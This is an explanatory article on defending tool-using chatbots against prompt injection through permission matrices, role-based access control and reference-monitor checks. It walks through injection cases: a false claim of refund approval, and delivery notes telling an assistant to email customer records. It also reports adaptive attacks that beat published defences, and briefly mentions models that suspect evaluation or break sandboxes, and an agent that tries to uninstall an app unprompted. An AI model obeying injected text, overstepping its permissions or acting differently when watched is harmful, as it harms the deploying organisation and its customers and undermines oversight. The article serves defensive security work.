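# Role-based access control as a safeguard against prompt injection in chatbots

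## What can go wrong when a chatbot can call back-end operations?

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The danger grows when an organisation connects a chatbot to its own systems, because the model can then look up an order, change a delivery address or issue a refund. Back-end operations are functions like these that read or change the organisation's data or systems. A front end is an interface through which requests enter, such as a public chatbot, a customer app or an administrator console.

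Role-based access control (RBAC) is an established way of limiting who can do what in a computer system. Permissions attach to named roles, and users and components get permissions only through their roles. For a chatbot, the rules can be written as a permission matrix, a table of which front ends may run which operations. Ordinary code outside the model checks this table before any operation runs. Whether a chatbot needs RBAC depends on how prompt injection works and how often it still succeeds.

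### How text becomes an operation

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. All of a chatbot's output comes from this loop, including any requests to other systems.

An imaginary retailer has a support chatbot that can use three operations, `find_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. When a conversation opens, the retailer's software assembles one long text. It begins with the system prompt, which holds the retailer's standing instructions (refund damaged goods only, for example), and a description of each operation with the arguments it takes. The customer's message follows. If the answer depends on a document, a web page or a customer record, the software fetches it and adds its contents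 to the same text.

Sometimes the model outputs a tool call instead of a reply. A tool call is a structured request for software to run an operation with given arguments, such as `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. The software, not the model, runs the function, using whatever credentials the retailer gave the chatbot. It then appends the result to the sequence, and the model continues from there. One customer question can trigger several rounds of tool calls.

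The retailer's rule, the customer's complaint and a fetched web page all reach the model as tokens in one sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the system prompt priority, but the markers are tokens too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, told a 2026 conference that no reliable mechanism enforces privilege boundaries between system prompts, user queries and retrieved content.

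In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. Suppose a customer of the retailer has received an undamaged television but wants a refund anyway. He writes that a supervisor has already approved the refund and that the rule about damage does not apply to his order. The model's input now contains two incompatible instructions. Training makes the model favour the retailer's, so it will usually refuse. When it does not, it emits `issue_refund` with his order number, and the software runs the call. The customer gets the money without breaking into any system, because the payment system received a well-formed request from a trusted component.

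In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in data the model will read, without having to converse with the model. For example, an attacker places an order with a retailer and writes in the delivery notes that anyone processing it should send recent customer records to an outside address. An employee later asks the retailer's internal assistant to summarise the open orders. The assistant calls `find_order`, the software appends the results to the model's input, including the delivery notes, and the model next outputs a `send_email` call with the attacker's address. The software runs that call with the assistant's credentials. The employee asked for nothing improper and may see only a normal summary.

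Both kinds have occurred outside the laboratory. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that attackers have used prompt injection to extract the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine and to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an indirect injection extract data without any action by the user.

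### The confused deputy

This pattern long predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had to record statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

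No single piece of code had malfunctioned. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence its owners had given it. It could not indicate which one it was using for a given request. The term "confused deputy" has come to mean a component with legitimate authority that someone with less authority tricks into misusing that authority.

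Tymshare's engineers first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, so the compiler would not need to use its own authority to write to a file that the user had named.

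Like the compiler, the retailer's chatbot takes requests from people who lack its authority, in this case the authority to pay refunds on the retailer's behalf. Hardy could identify the line in the compiler that wrote the debugging output and redesign the system around it, but a language model has no corresponding line where it switches from one authority to another.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

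SQL injection, a problem many web developers know, looks similar to prompt injection. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can write part of the query and so read or alter the database. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program passes the query and the input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction.

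In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against expecting a fix for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research, explains the difference. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction, but a language model only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The model processes that line the same way it processes the recruiter's instructions, as text to continue from.

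David C argues that detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He expects these methods to reduce the risk of prompt injection, but warns buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop it completely.

David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can steer the model into using any tool it has, so the impact of an injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. Protection should then come mainly from deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. He commends a rule from an online exchange between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should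 drop to those of any party whose text it processes. An assistant reading a stranger's email would have only the access one would give the stranger. The Record reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

His argument is about how current models work, and he claims only "a good chance", not a proof. Somebody may yet build a model with an enforced boundary. Even if he is right about architecture, training might push the success rate of attacks so low that it no longer matters, and that can be tested.

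### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The most thorough test of defences against prompt injection comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They objected that developers usually test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, so they used adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence. The attacker tries a text on the defended system, scores the result, then revises the text and repeats the process. Three versions were automated, using gradients, reinforcement learning and a genetic search in which a language model suggested the mutations. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

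Of the twelve published defences studied, some guard against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of the model.

| Defence | Method | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Add an optimised protective prompt | 96% to 98% |
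| StruQ | Train the model on examples of injection | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Train the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Flag suspicious text with a separate detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Flag suspicious text with a separate detector | 71% |
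| Data Sentinel | Check that a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text | Every case tested |
| MELON | Run the model twice, once without the user's request, and compare tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows the defence |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, and the reported figure for MetaSecAlign was 2%. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search attack with human competitors on a subset of scenarios. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, and the humans, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

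A filter's detector is itself a neural network, which an attacker can fool along with the model behind it. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office procedure, so a detector could catch them only by also flagging a lot of innocent text. Stacking several detectors did not solve the problem. Trained refusal also failed, because models learned to resist the attacks they were trained on, while new attacks often worked by imitating system-level instructions. Similarly, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences for tool-using models and bypassed each one more than half the time.

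These percentages overstate what an ordinary criminal would achieve. The researchers gave themselves ample computing power, and in the detector tests they fed the detector's confidence score back to the attack, which a real service does not have to reveal. They also caution against using these figures to rank the defences, since the test set-ups differed, and they still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks. But a near-zero score on a fixed test does not show that a defence is safe against somebody who keeps trying. All twelve defences depend on how a model or a classifier responds to text, so the study provides no evidence either way about code that restricts which operations can run.

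### How often injection succeeds against the models of late 2026

Models have improved a good deal since then. Developers publish test results in system cards, which accompany a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test it covers. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared there.

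The July figures for Opus 5 are therefore a fair guide. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injection, in which an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. Within fifteen attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The Decoder) reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate set of 129 browser scenarios run in Anthropic's own software.

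OpenAI reports the share of attacks that a model withstands, rather than the share that succeed. According to Cross, it reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 got through. A retailer's exposure depends heavily on which model it has bought, because attack success rates vary widely across the industry. Gray Swan's tracker, in figures published in December, lists rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

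An attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends heavily on how the test is run, most obviously on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 5, that gives about 3% at fifteen attempts, near the measured 2.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, fared worse. VentureBeat reported from its system card that, in a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be practically 100%, so some scenarios evidently resisted every attempt. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

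Safeguards around the model also affect the rate at which attacks succeed. According to VentureBeat's report on the May card for Opus 4.8, attacks on the browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A low published rate may describe the developer's whole product, and a business that connects the model alone to its own tools does not automatically get the same protection.

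Test results also depend on the choice of attacks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April, covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. Attackers can also spread an attack over several messages. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, Cisco tested 15 models from late 2025 and early 2026. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.7% of attacks over several turns. Cisco's categories include hate speech and specialised advice, so a successful attack often means that the model produced forbidden text, not that it executed an operation.

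Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the outputs of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, than in those of any other recent Claude model. According to the article, Anthropic accepts that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. Newer models can also become less resistant to jailbreaks. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it adjusted both models' refusals after seeing such regressions.

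Even the best of these rates is above zero, and attackers can try a public chatbot as often as they like. At 0.2% per attempt, a thousand attempts should yield about two successes. How much harm those do depends on what the chatbot is permitted to do. If the retailer's chatbot can only look up the logged-in customer's own order, the attacker gains almost nothing. If it can refund any order for any amount, the two successes could be expensive, even though the model is equally robust in both cases. Two security principles start from the assumption that the attacker will sometimes get past the model. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its job needs. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not by itself cause the harm, though its effectiveness depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently.

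## What is a permission matrix, and how does it limit the damage?

A permission matrix has a row for each front end and a column for each operation. The idea dates from 1971, when designers wanted to keep the users and programs on a shared computer from harming one another.

### Lampson's access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, set out an abstract model general enough to describe almost all the protection schemes then in use. It has objects, such as files and terminals, and domains, which have access to the objects. A domain is the context in which a program runs, and Lampson started from the idea that "different contexts have different powers". The access matrix has a row for each domain and a column for each object, and each cell lists what the domain may do to the object, such as read it or write to it. When a program tries to read a file, the file-handling software checks the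 matching cell and refuses unless it contains "read".

Each row of the matrix belongs to a context, so one person can appear in several rows. Lampson's simplest example is a processor with two states, supervisor and user. Only a program in the supervisor state can halt the machine, regardless of who is using it. He also observed that the reasons for protecting users from each other apply equally to programs, since a faulty or malicious program can do the same damage as a careless or malicious user.

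The software that consults the matrix has to know which row applies. Lampson explained this with an idealised system in which programs communicate only by sending messages. The system puts the sender's name at the front of each message, and the sender writes the rest. The sender cannot alter the name, so the receiver can rely on it. A chatbot likewise needs the software around the model to supply the name of the front end. If a customer then types that he is writing from the administrator console, he changes only the contents of his message.

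However, the name identifies only the immediate sender. If program A asks B for something, and B asks C on A's behalf, C receives a message with B's name on it and checks B's row. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file in much the same way.

The access matrix of a real operating system is mostly empty, so Lampson suggested storing it in pieces. Attaching each row to its domain produces a list of capabilities, the references that Hardy later recommended, while attaching each column to its object produces an access control list. A retailer with a handful of front ends and a few dozen operations can keep the whole table in one place.

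### Roles, users and sessions

In a large organisation, a matrix with a row for every employee would be tedious to maintain, and it would not settle who may change it. In a common scheme called discretionary access control, users can grant other people access to whatever they themselves control. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, objected that in many firms and civilian agencies the organisation owns the data, not its employees, so employees should not be able to give access away. They proposed tying permissions to jobs. For example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but cannot pass that permission on to a nurse.

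Commercial software already used roles in 1992, but there was no agreed definition of them. Ferraiolo and Kuhn, who worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplied three rules:

1. A user can run a transaction only while some role is active for that user.
2. The active role must be one that the organisation has authorised for the user.
3. The transaction must be one that the organisation has authorised for the active role.

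A transaction here is a program and the data it works on. Ferraiolo and Kuhn chose this unit because permissions to read and write are too coarse. A bank teller who records a deposit and an accounting supervisor who corrects one may need the same access to the same files, but they run different procedures and write different values. The retailer has the same reason to label a column "issue a refund" instead of "write to the payments database".

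Under their third rule, a user can run a transaction only if the user's role includes it, and further restrictions can still apply. Their example is a trainee who has the supervisor role but may use only some of its transactions. The rule therefore also allows a restriction that depends on the front end.

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave the version that most later work builds on. Their base model, RBAC0, has these parts:

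- *U*, *R*, *P* and *S* are the sets of users, roles, permissions and sessions.
- *UA* ⊆ *U* × *R* is the user assignment, a list of pairs showing which user has which role.
- *PA* ⊆ *P* × *R* is the permission assignment, a list of pairs showing which role has which permission.
- Each session *s* belongs to one user, and roles(*s*) is the set of roles active in it, which must come from that user's own roles.

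The permissions available in a session are the union of those attached to its active roles:

permissions(*s*) = ⋃ { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* }, over all *r* in roles(*s*)

At the retailer, *PA* might attach "issue a refund" to the role of support employee, and *UA* would list the people who have that role. When someone moves from support to the warehouse, an administrator changes a pair in *UA* without changing *PA*. This is convenient because, as a NIST study of 28 organisations found, a role's permissions change more slowly than the people in it. According to NIST's history of RBAC, the American National Standards Institute adopted a descendant of these models as a standard in 2004.

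Permissions in RBAC0 grant access and never forbid it. A user has a permission only if an active role supplies it. This matches default deny, the rule that software refuses a call unless a permission explicitly allows it. A new operation therefore starts with a column of zeros in the permission matrix, meaning that no role can call it yet.

Sessions let one person hold different permissions at the same time. An employee with a powerful role can leave it inactive for routine work and activate it in another window when a task requires it. Software can switch permissions on and off in much finer steps than people would tolerate. *CreepScope* (2026) compares four schedules for granting permissions to an agent, a language model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls. The loosest gives the agent every permission in its field of work for the whole task. Of the two intermediate schedules,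 one grants everything the task will need at the start, and the other grants each permission as it is needed and takes none back. The strictest, called a step lease, grants the permissions for a single step and removes them when the step ends.

### When the row is a front end

A support employee who issues refunds in the retailer's staff console might use the same account to ask the public chatbot about her own parcel. She is still entitled to issue refunds, but the retailer has no reason to let her do so through the chatbot, where an attacker may have steered the model with text it fetched.

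RBAC0 does not prevent this by itself. It lets the user choose which roles are active, so her chatbot session could activate the support role. Adding a separate chatbot role to her session would not help, because a session has the union of its roles' permissions, and adding a role can never remove any. Sandhu and colleagues put restrictions on role activation in a more advanced model, RBAC2, and a designer could use one to keep the support role out of chatbot sessions. A simpler approach is to keep a separate table for the front ends and allow an action only if both tables permit it.

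Let *M*(*f*, *o*) be 1 if front end *f* may run operation *o*, and 0 otherwise. This is the permission matrix. Let *H*(*u*, *o*) be 1 if user *u* has operation *o* through some role, and 0 otherwise. The effective permission of a call is the product of the two:

*E*(*f*, *u*, *o*) = *M*(*f*, *o*) × *H*(*u*, *o*)

The product is 1 only if both factors are 1, so an operation is available only if both the front end and the user may perform it. The support employee has *H* = 1 for refunds in either interface. The staff console has *M* = 1 and the chatbot has *M* = 0, so her refund goes through in the console but fails in the chatbot. A customer who somehow opened the staff console could not issue a refund either, because *M* would be 1 but *H* would be 0.

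Business software already works this way. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* defines the effective permissions of an application acting for a signed-in user as those that the user and the application both have. In its example, an administrator gives an application permission to update every profile in an organisation. An employee without that permission still cannot use the application to update a colleague's profile.

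The two factors protect against different attacks. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) illustrates the confused deputy with an employee who asks an assistant to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the assistant does, because it also performs administrative tasks. The software runs the query if it checks only the assistant's permissions, but blocks it if it also checks the user's factor, *H* = 0.

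In the earlier example of indirect injection, by contrast, the employee who asked for a summary of open orders may well have permission to send customer records by email, which the attacker exploits through the delivery note. *H* is then 1, so the check on the user doesn't stop the call. The call fails only if the assistant's own row has a 0 for sending email. An organisation that checks only the user's rights is therefore most exposed when its most senior staff use the assistant.

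Many public chatbots have no signed-in user. Microsoft calls this app-only access, in which an application acts under its own identity. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* requires an administrator to consent to these permissions. With no user to check, *H* drops out of the formula, and the chatbot's row in the matrix is the only limit. An organisation can get the same result by creating a role for anonymous visitors, as long as somebody decides which permissions that role contains.

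Pan and Hou (2026) describe a similar production system in *Agent-First Tool APIs*. It manages work orders for chains of stores, and its language model can call 85 tools, of which 45 only read data. The system checks every call against a matrix of zeros and ones, with roles as rows and tools as columns. A store manager may create and search tickets but may not change a brand's configuration. The model and the dashboard that people use have separate interfaces but share the same data and permission framework. Pan and Hou argue that an agent needs a layer of permissions beyond those of the user it acts for. They report on a single company's system, so their paper shows that such a matrix can work in practice but not how common the approach is.

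### A shop with four front ends

This example uses invented numbers to show how the matrix affects the retailer's losses. Each column gives an operation and the loss from one abusive call. Reading a stranger's order reveals an address and costs the retailer $50 in compensation, while exporting the customer table costs $200,000 in notifications, legal fees and lost business.

| Front end | Search help pages ($0) | Read an order ($50) | Open a ticket ($0) | Issue a refund ($500) | Delete an account ($1,000) | Export the customer table ($200,000) | Worst single call |
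|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $50 |
| Customer app | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Staff console | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $500 |
| Administrator console | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $200,000 |

In the matrix, customers and support staff each have permissions the other lacks. Customers can close their accounts in the app, which support staff cannot do from their console, and staff can issue refunds, which the app does not allow.

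If *L*(*o*) is the loss from one abusive call to operation *o*, the worst-case loss for a front end is the largest *L*(*o*) among the operations it may run:

*W*(*f*) = max { *L*(*o*) : *M*(*f*, *o*) = 1 }

Suppose the retailer first connected the chatbot with credentials that worked for all six operations. An attacker who got past the model could export the customer table, so the worst single call would cost $200,000. With the matrix, the model may still output a call to export the table, but the software blocks it. The worst call that can succeed is reading an order, which would cost $50.

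The matrix does not change the chance that an injection steers the model. In one of the tests described earlier, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases. If attacks on the shop succeeded at the same rate, and each success gave the attacker one call of their choice, the matrix would cut the expected loss per attempt from $400 to 10 cents. To get the same reduction by improving the model alone, its developer would have to cut the success rate by a factor of 4,000, to one attempt in two million.

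These figures are for one call, and a successful injection may make several. An attacker who read 4,000 orders through the chatbot, at a loss of $50 each, would cost the retailer as much as one export of the customer table. The matrix doesn't limit the number of calls, and a 1 in the order column covers a stranger's order as well as the customer's own. The retailer needs other rules to limit how many calls the chatbot can make and which records it can reach.

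The example also depends on its estimates of loss. The retailer could be wrong by half about the cost of an export and still draw the same matrix, since no sensible estimate would justify letting a public chatbot run one. An error in the estimate for reading orders would matter more. If one customer in a thousand is hiding from a violent former partner, disclosing an address could do harm far beyond $50, and the retailer might want the chatbot to show the delivery status without the address.

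RBAC alone does not guarantee any of this. Sandhu and colleagues point out that a security officer can configure a role-based system in a way that violates least privilege. If every cell in the permission matrix contained a 1, the chatbot's worst call would again cost $200,000.

### Reach

The retailer's chatbot cannot issue refunds, so when a customer wants one, it opens a ticket and a member of staff decides whether to grant the refund. After a few months the queue is long, so the retailer adds a back-office agent, a second language model that reads tickets, looks up the orders and issues refunds. Customers never talk to this agent. Its own row in the matrix has a 1 for reading orders and a 1 for issuing refunds.

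The man with the undamaged television now asks the chatbot to open a ticket saying that the set arrived broken and a supervisor has approved a refund. The chatbot opens it without malfunctioning, because it has permission to open tickets and its job includes recording complaints. The back-office agent later reads the ticket and outputs a refund call. The software finds a 1 for refunds in the agent's row and runs the call. Both permission checks worked as designed, but the retailer still lost $500, even though the chatbot's own refund cell is 0.

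The matrix misses this because it is checked one call at a time. Sandhu and colleagues state that controlling sequences of operations is outside the scope of RBAC, but that other controls can be layered on top to do it. To see what the chatbot can cause, the retailer also has to trace the connections between components. Lampson's model can represent these connections because domains are themselves objects in his matrix. His sample table includes "call" entries that let one domain call another.

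The reach of a front end is every operation it can cause to run, directly or through other components. To calculate it, list all the components, including internal ones, and let *C*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if component *x* can cause component *y* to act. Give every component a row in *M*. The product *CM* then shows which operations each component can cause through one intermediary, *C*²*M* through two, and so on. Adding these up, and counting any positive total as 1, gives the reach:

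*R* = *M* + *CM* + *C*²*M* + …

With *n* components, the sum can stop after *C* to the power *n* − 1, since a longer chain would only revisit a component. Following all such chains gives what mathematicians call a transitive closure. In the shop, *C*(chatbot, agent) is 1 and *M*(agent, refund) is 1, so *R*(chatbot, refund) is 1 although *M*(chatbot, refund) is 0. The chatbot's worst case rises from $50 to $500, which is still 400 times less than the export.

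One more connection would undo the whole reduction in worst-case damage. Suppose the administrator console also has an assistant that runs with the console's permissions, so it can export the customer table. When an administrator asks it for a weekly summary of complaints, it reads the tickets, including any that an attacker has written. An attacker's instructions can then reach a component that can export the table, so the chatbot's worst case is $200,000 again, even though its row in the matrix hasn't changed.

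The shop's components influence each other through stored text, which a list of which program calls which would miss. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, draws a graph that includes these indirect routes. An arc can run from one agent to another if the first can write to a resource that the second can read, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as running both ways, because an answer can carry an injection as easily as a question. To keep the graph manageable, he keeps only arcs whose potential impact exceeds a threshold that the organisation sets. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach.

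*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from a phone. A user asks an agent that handles text messages to read out a new one. That agent forwards a request to a second agent, which manages the phone's settings, and the second agent tries to uninstall an app the user never asked to remove.

Information can leak back along the same routes, even without an attacker. *EAIR* (2026) tests this with an assistant that can look people up only in a public directory and a specialist agent that can read their full records. A low-privilege user makes a legitimate planning request that never mentions private data. The assistant cannot complete the task alone, so it must question the specialist, which answers in free text for the assistant to pass on. Unique markers hidden in four fields of each record show whether the answer included private details. Similarly,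 in the shop, the back-office agent might write a customer's payment history into a ticket that the chatbot can display.

Reach is an upper limit on what can happen. Parisel describes his measure as one of exposure and does not claim that influence along every path leads to an action. An arc from the chatbot to the back-office agent means an attacker can put text in front of the agent, which may still refuse to act on it. If the component that issues refunds were ordinary code that paid only when the carrier had recorded a parcel as lost, the wording of the ticket would not affect it. Whoever draws the graph could then omit that arc, but should be sure of the reason.

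Parisel also cites a classic result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who showed that it is generally difficult to decide whether somebody can acquire a right when rights can change. Lampson's matrix has this difficulty because an entry can carry a "copy flag" that lets its holder pass the access on. The retailer's problem is far easier as long as only an administrator can change the matrix and components cannot grant each other permissions. Whenever a cell or a connection changes, a short program can then compute what each front end can reach.

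Finding all the connections is harder. *CreepScope* lists places to look for what an agent can reach, including active access tokens, delegated credentials and cached sessions. Its simulation has no delegation, so an agent can reach only what its direct permissions allow. *CreepScope* warns that an audit of a live system would have to test both an agent's direct permissions and what it can reach.

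### Carrying the caller's limits along the path

The reach calculation assumes that every component uses its full permissions whoever set it in motion. A designer can change that by extending the intersection rule from one call to a whole chain. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines the authority of a path as the set of tools that every component on it may use:

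*T*(path) = *T*₀ ∩ *T*₁ ∩ … ∩ *T*ₖ

The chatbot is allowed to search help pages, read orders and open tickets, and the back-office agent is allowed to read orders and issue refunds. The only permission they share is reading orders. When the agent acts on a request from the chatbot, it can therefore look up the order but not issue a refund, and the most damage the chatbot can cause falls back to $50. The agent can still issue refunds requested through the staff console, because the console's row in the matrix includes that permission.

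*DelegateGuard* (2026) enforces a similar rule when one agent hands a task to another. The first agent holds a grant that records its purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may run and the places it may send results. It can issue a second grant only if everything in that grant is also in its own. Each grant also has a depth, which must fall with every handover, so the chain cannot continue forever. In the paper's example, an agent that summarises contracts can pass a narrower grant to a formatting agent. If the new grant included an outside web address as a destination, the system would reject it before the formatting agent received anything.

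Both rules depend on where a request came from, and tickets make that hard to trace. The chatbot writes a ticket to a database, and the back-office agent picks it up an hour later under its own authority. The chatbot never calls the agent or gives it a grant, so *DelegateGuard*'s condition has no parent grant to compare. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) addresses this with two separate graphs. The first records who delegated authority to whom, and the second records where content came from and where it can go. Before an operation runs, the software checks the first graph for what authority is available and the second for whether the content behind the call is entitled to use it. For the shop, this means the ticket software, not the chatbot's model, must record on each ticket which front end created it. The agent's software would then read that name and apply the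 chatbot's row of the matrix.

The retailer added the back-office agent so that customers could get refunds through the chatbot without waiting, but a strict intersection forbids this. If the retailer exempts refunds from the rule, it should accept that a single chatbot call could cost it as much as $500 and limit the agent's refunds accordingly.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe an older compromise, separation of duty, under which no individual may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. In their standard example, one person initiates a payment and another authorises it. *A Policy Algebra* allows something similar, since a path through a component that requires approval for an action is valid only with evidence of that approval. The retailer could let the agent prepare refunds from chatbot tickets and have an employee release the money from the staff console. An injected ticket would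 then produce a proposed refund, and whether the $500 was paid would depend on how carefully the employee read it.

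## Where must the permission check sit so that the model cannot override it?

A retailer's permission matrix limits losses only if ordinary code checks it before every operation, whatever the model outputs. If the retailer instead copied the matrix into the chatbot's system prompt and told the model to obey it, an injection that overcomes the retailer's other instructions could overcome this one too. Operating system designers worked out what code needs to perform such a check in the early 1970s.

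### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported an expert panel's conclusion that no system then on the market could support this safely. Earlier protection had aimed to keep outsiders away from the machine, but the panel was more worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who is in much the same position as a customer typing to a public chatbot.

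The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor. Under this concept, the system compares every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device with a list of authorised uses. Anderson drew the list as an access matrix like Lampson's. The hardware and software that make the comparison must meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with them.
2. They run on every attempt.
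3. They are small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson argued that any program that designers exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the first and third requirements itself. The HIS 635, a computer of the time, failed in this way. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off. The operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

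A language model is unsuitable for the permission check because an attacker can influence it with text and nobody can test its response to every possible input. A function that looks up one cell of a permission matrix may be twenty lines long, so a programmer can read all of it, and an automated test can try every combination of front end and operation.

Anderson was sceptical of "tiger teams", groups that test a system by trying to break into it. If a team fails, the system's security remains unknown, because the result depends on the team's skill. A low attack success rate against a language model may likewise reflect the attackers' lack of skill rather than the model's security. Engineers can examine a small permission check outside the model directly, as well as attack it.

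*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned Anderson's second requirement into a general design principle called complete mediation, which Wikipedia's article on the paper gives as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Two more of the paper's principles apply here: economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design small and simple, and fail-safe defaults, which correspond to default deny.

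For a chatbot, complete mediation means the check covers every tool, including the ones that look harmless. A tool that runs code written by the model is especially hard to control, because one permitted call can contain many unchecked operations. Anderson's panel similarly thought an ordinary machine could support a secure query system if users had only the query functions and could not write programs, although somebody might still have hidden a trap door in the software.

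### One request from login to execution

Suppose a customer of the retailer asks the chatbot where her parcel is. A request that passes through a proper check goes through seven steps:

1. **Login.** The website checks her password and, if she has set one up, a second factor.
2. **Session token.** The server creates a token containing her customer number and the name of the front end, and signs it. Her browser sends the token with every message.
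3. **Tool list.** The software around the model verifies the token, consults the matrix and puts descriptions of the permitted operations into the model's input. It keeps the token itself out of that input.
4. **Model.** The model processes the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the customer's message.
5. **Proposed call.** The model outputs `find_order` with an order number. Nothing has run yet.
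6. **Permission check.** Separate code takes the name of the operation from the model's output, and the customer and front end from the verified token. It then looks up whether both may run the operation.
7. **Execution.** If both may, the code runs the operation and returns the result. Otherwise it returns an error and records the attempt.

The signature prevents the customer from editing her token. The server computes a short code, or tag, from the token's contents and a secret key, and attaches it. If she changed "public chatbot" to "administrator console", the tag would no longer match the contents, and she could not compute a new one without the key.

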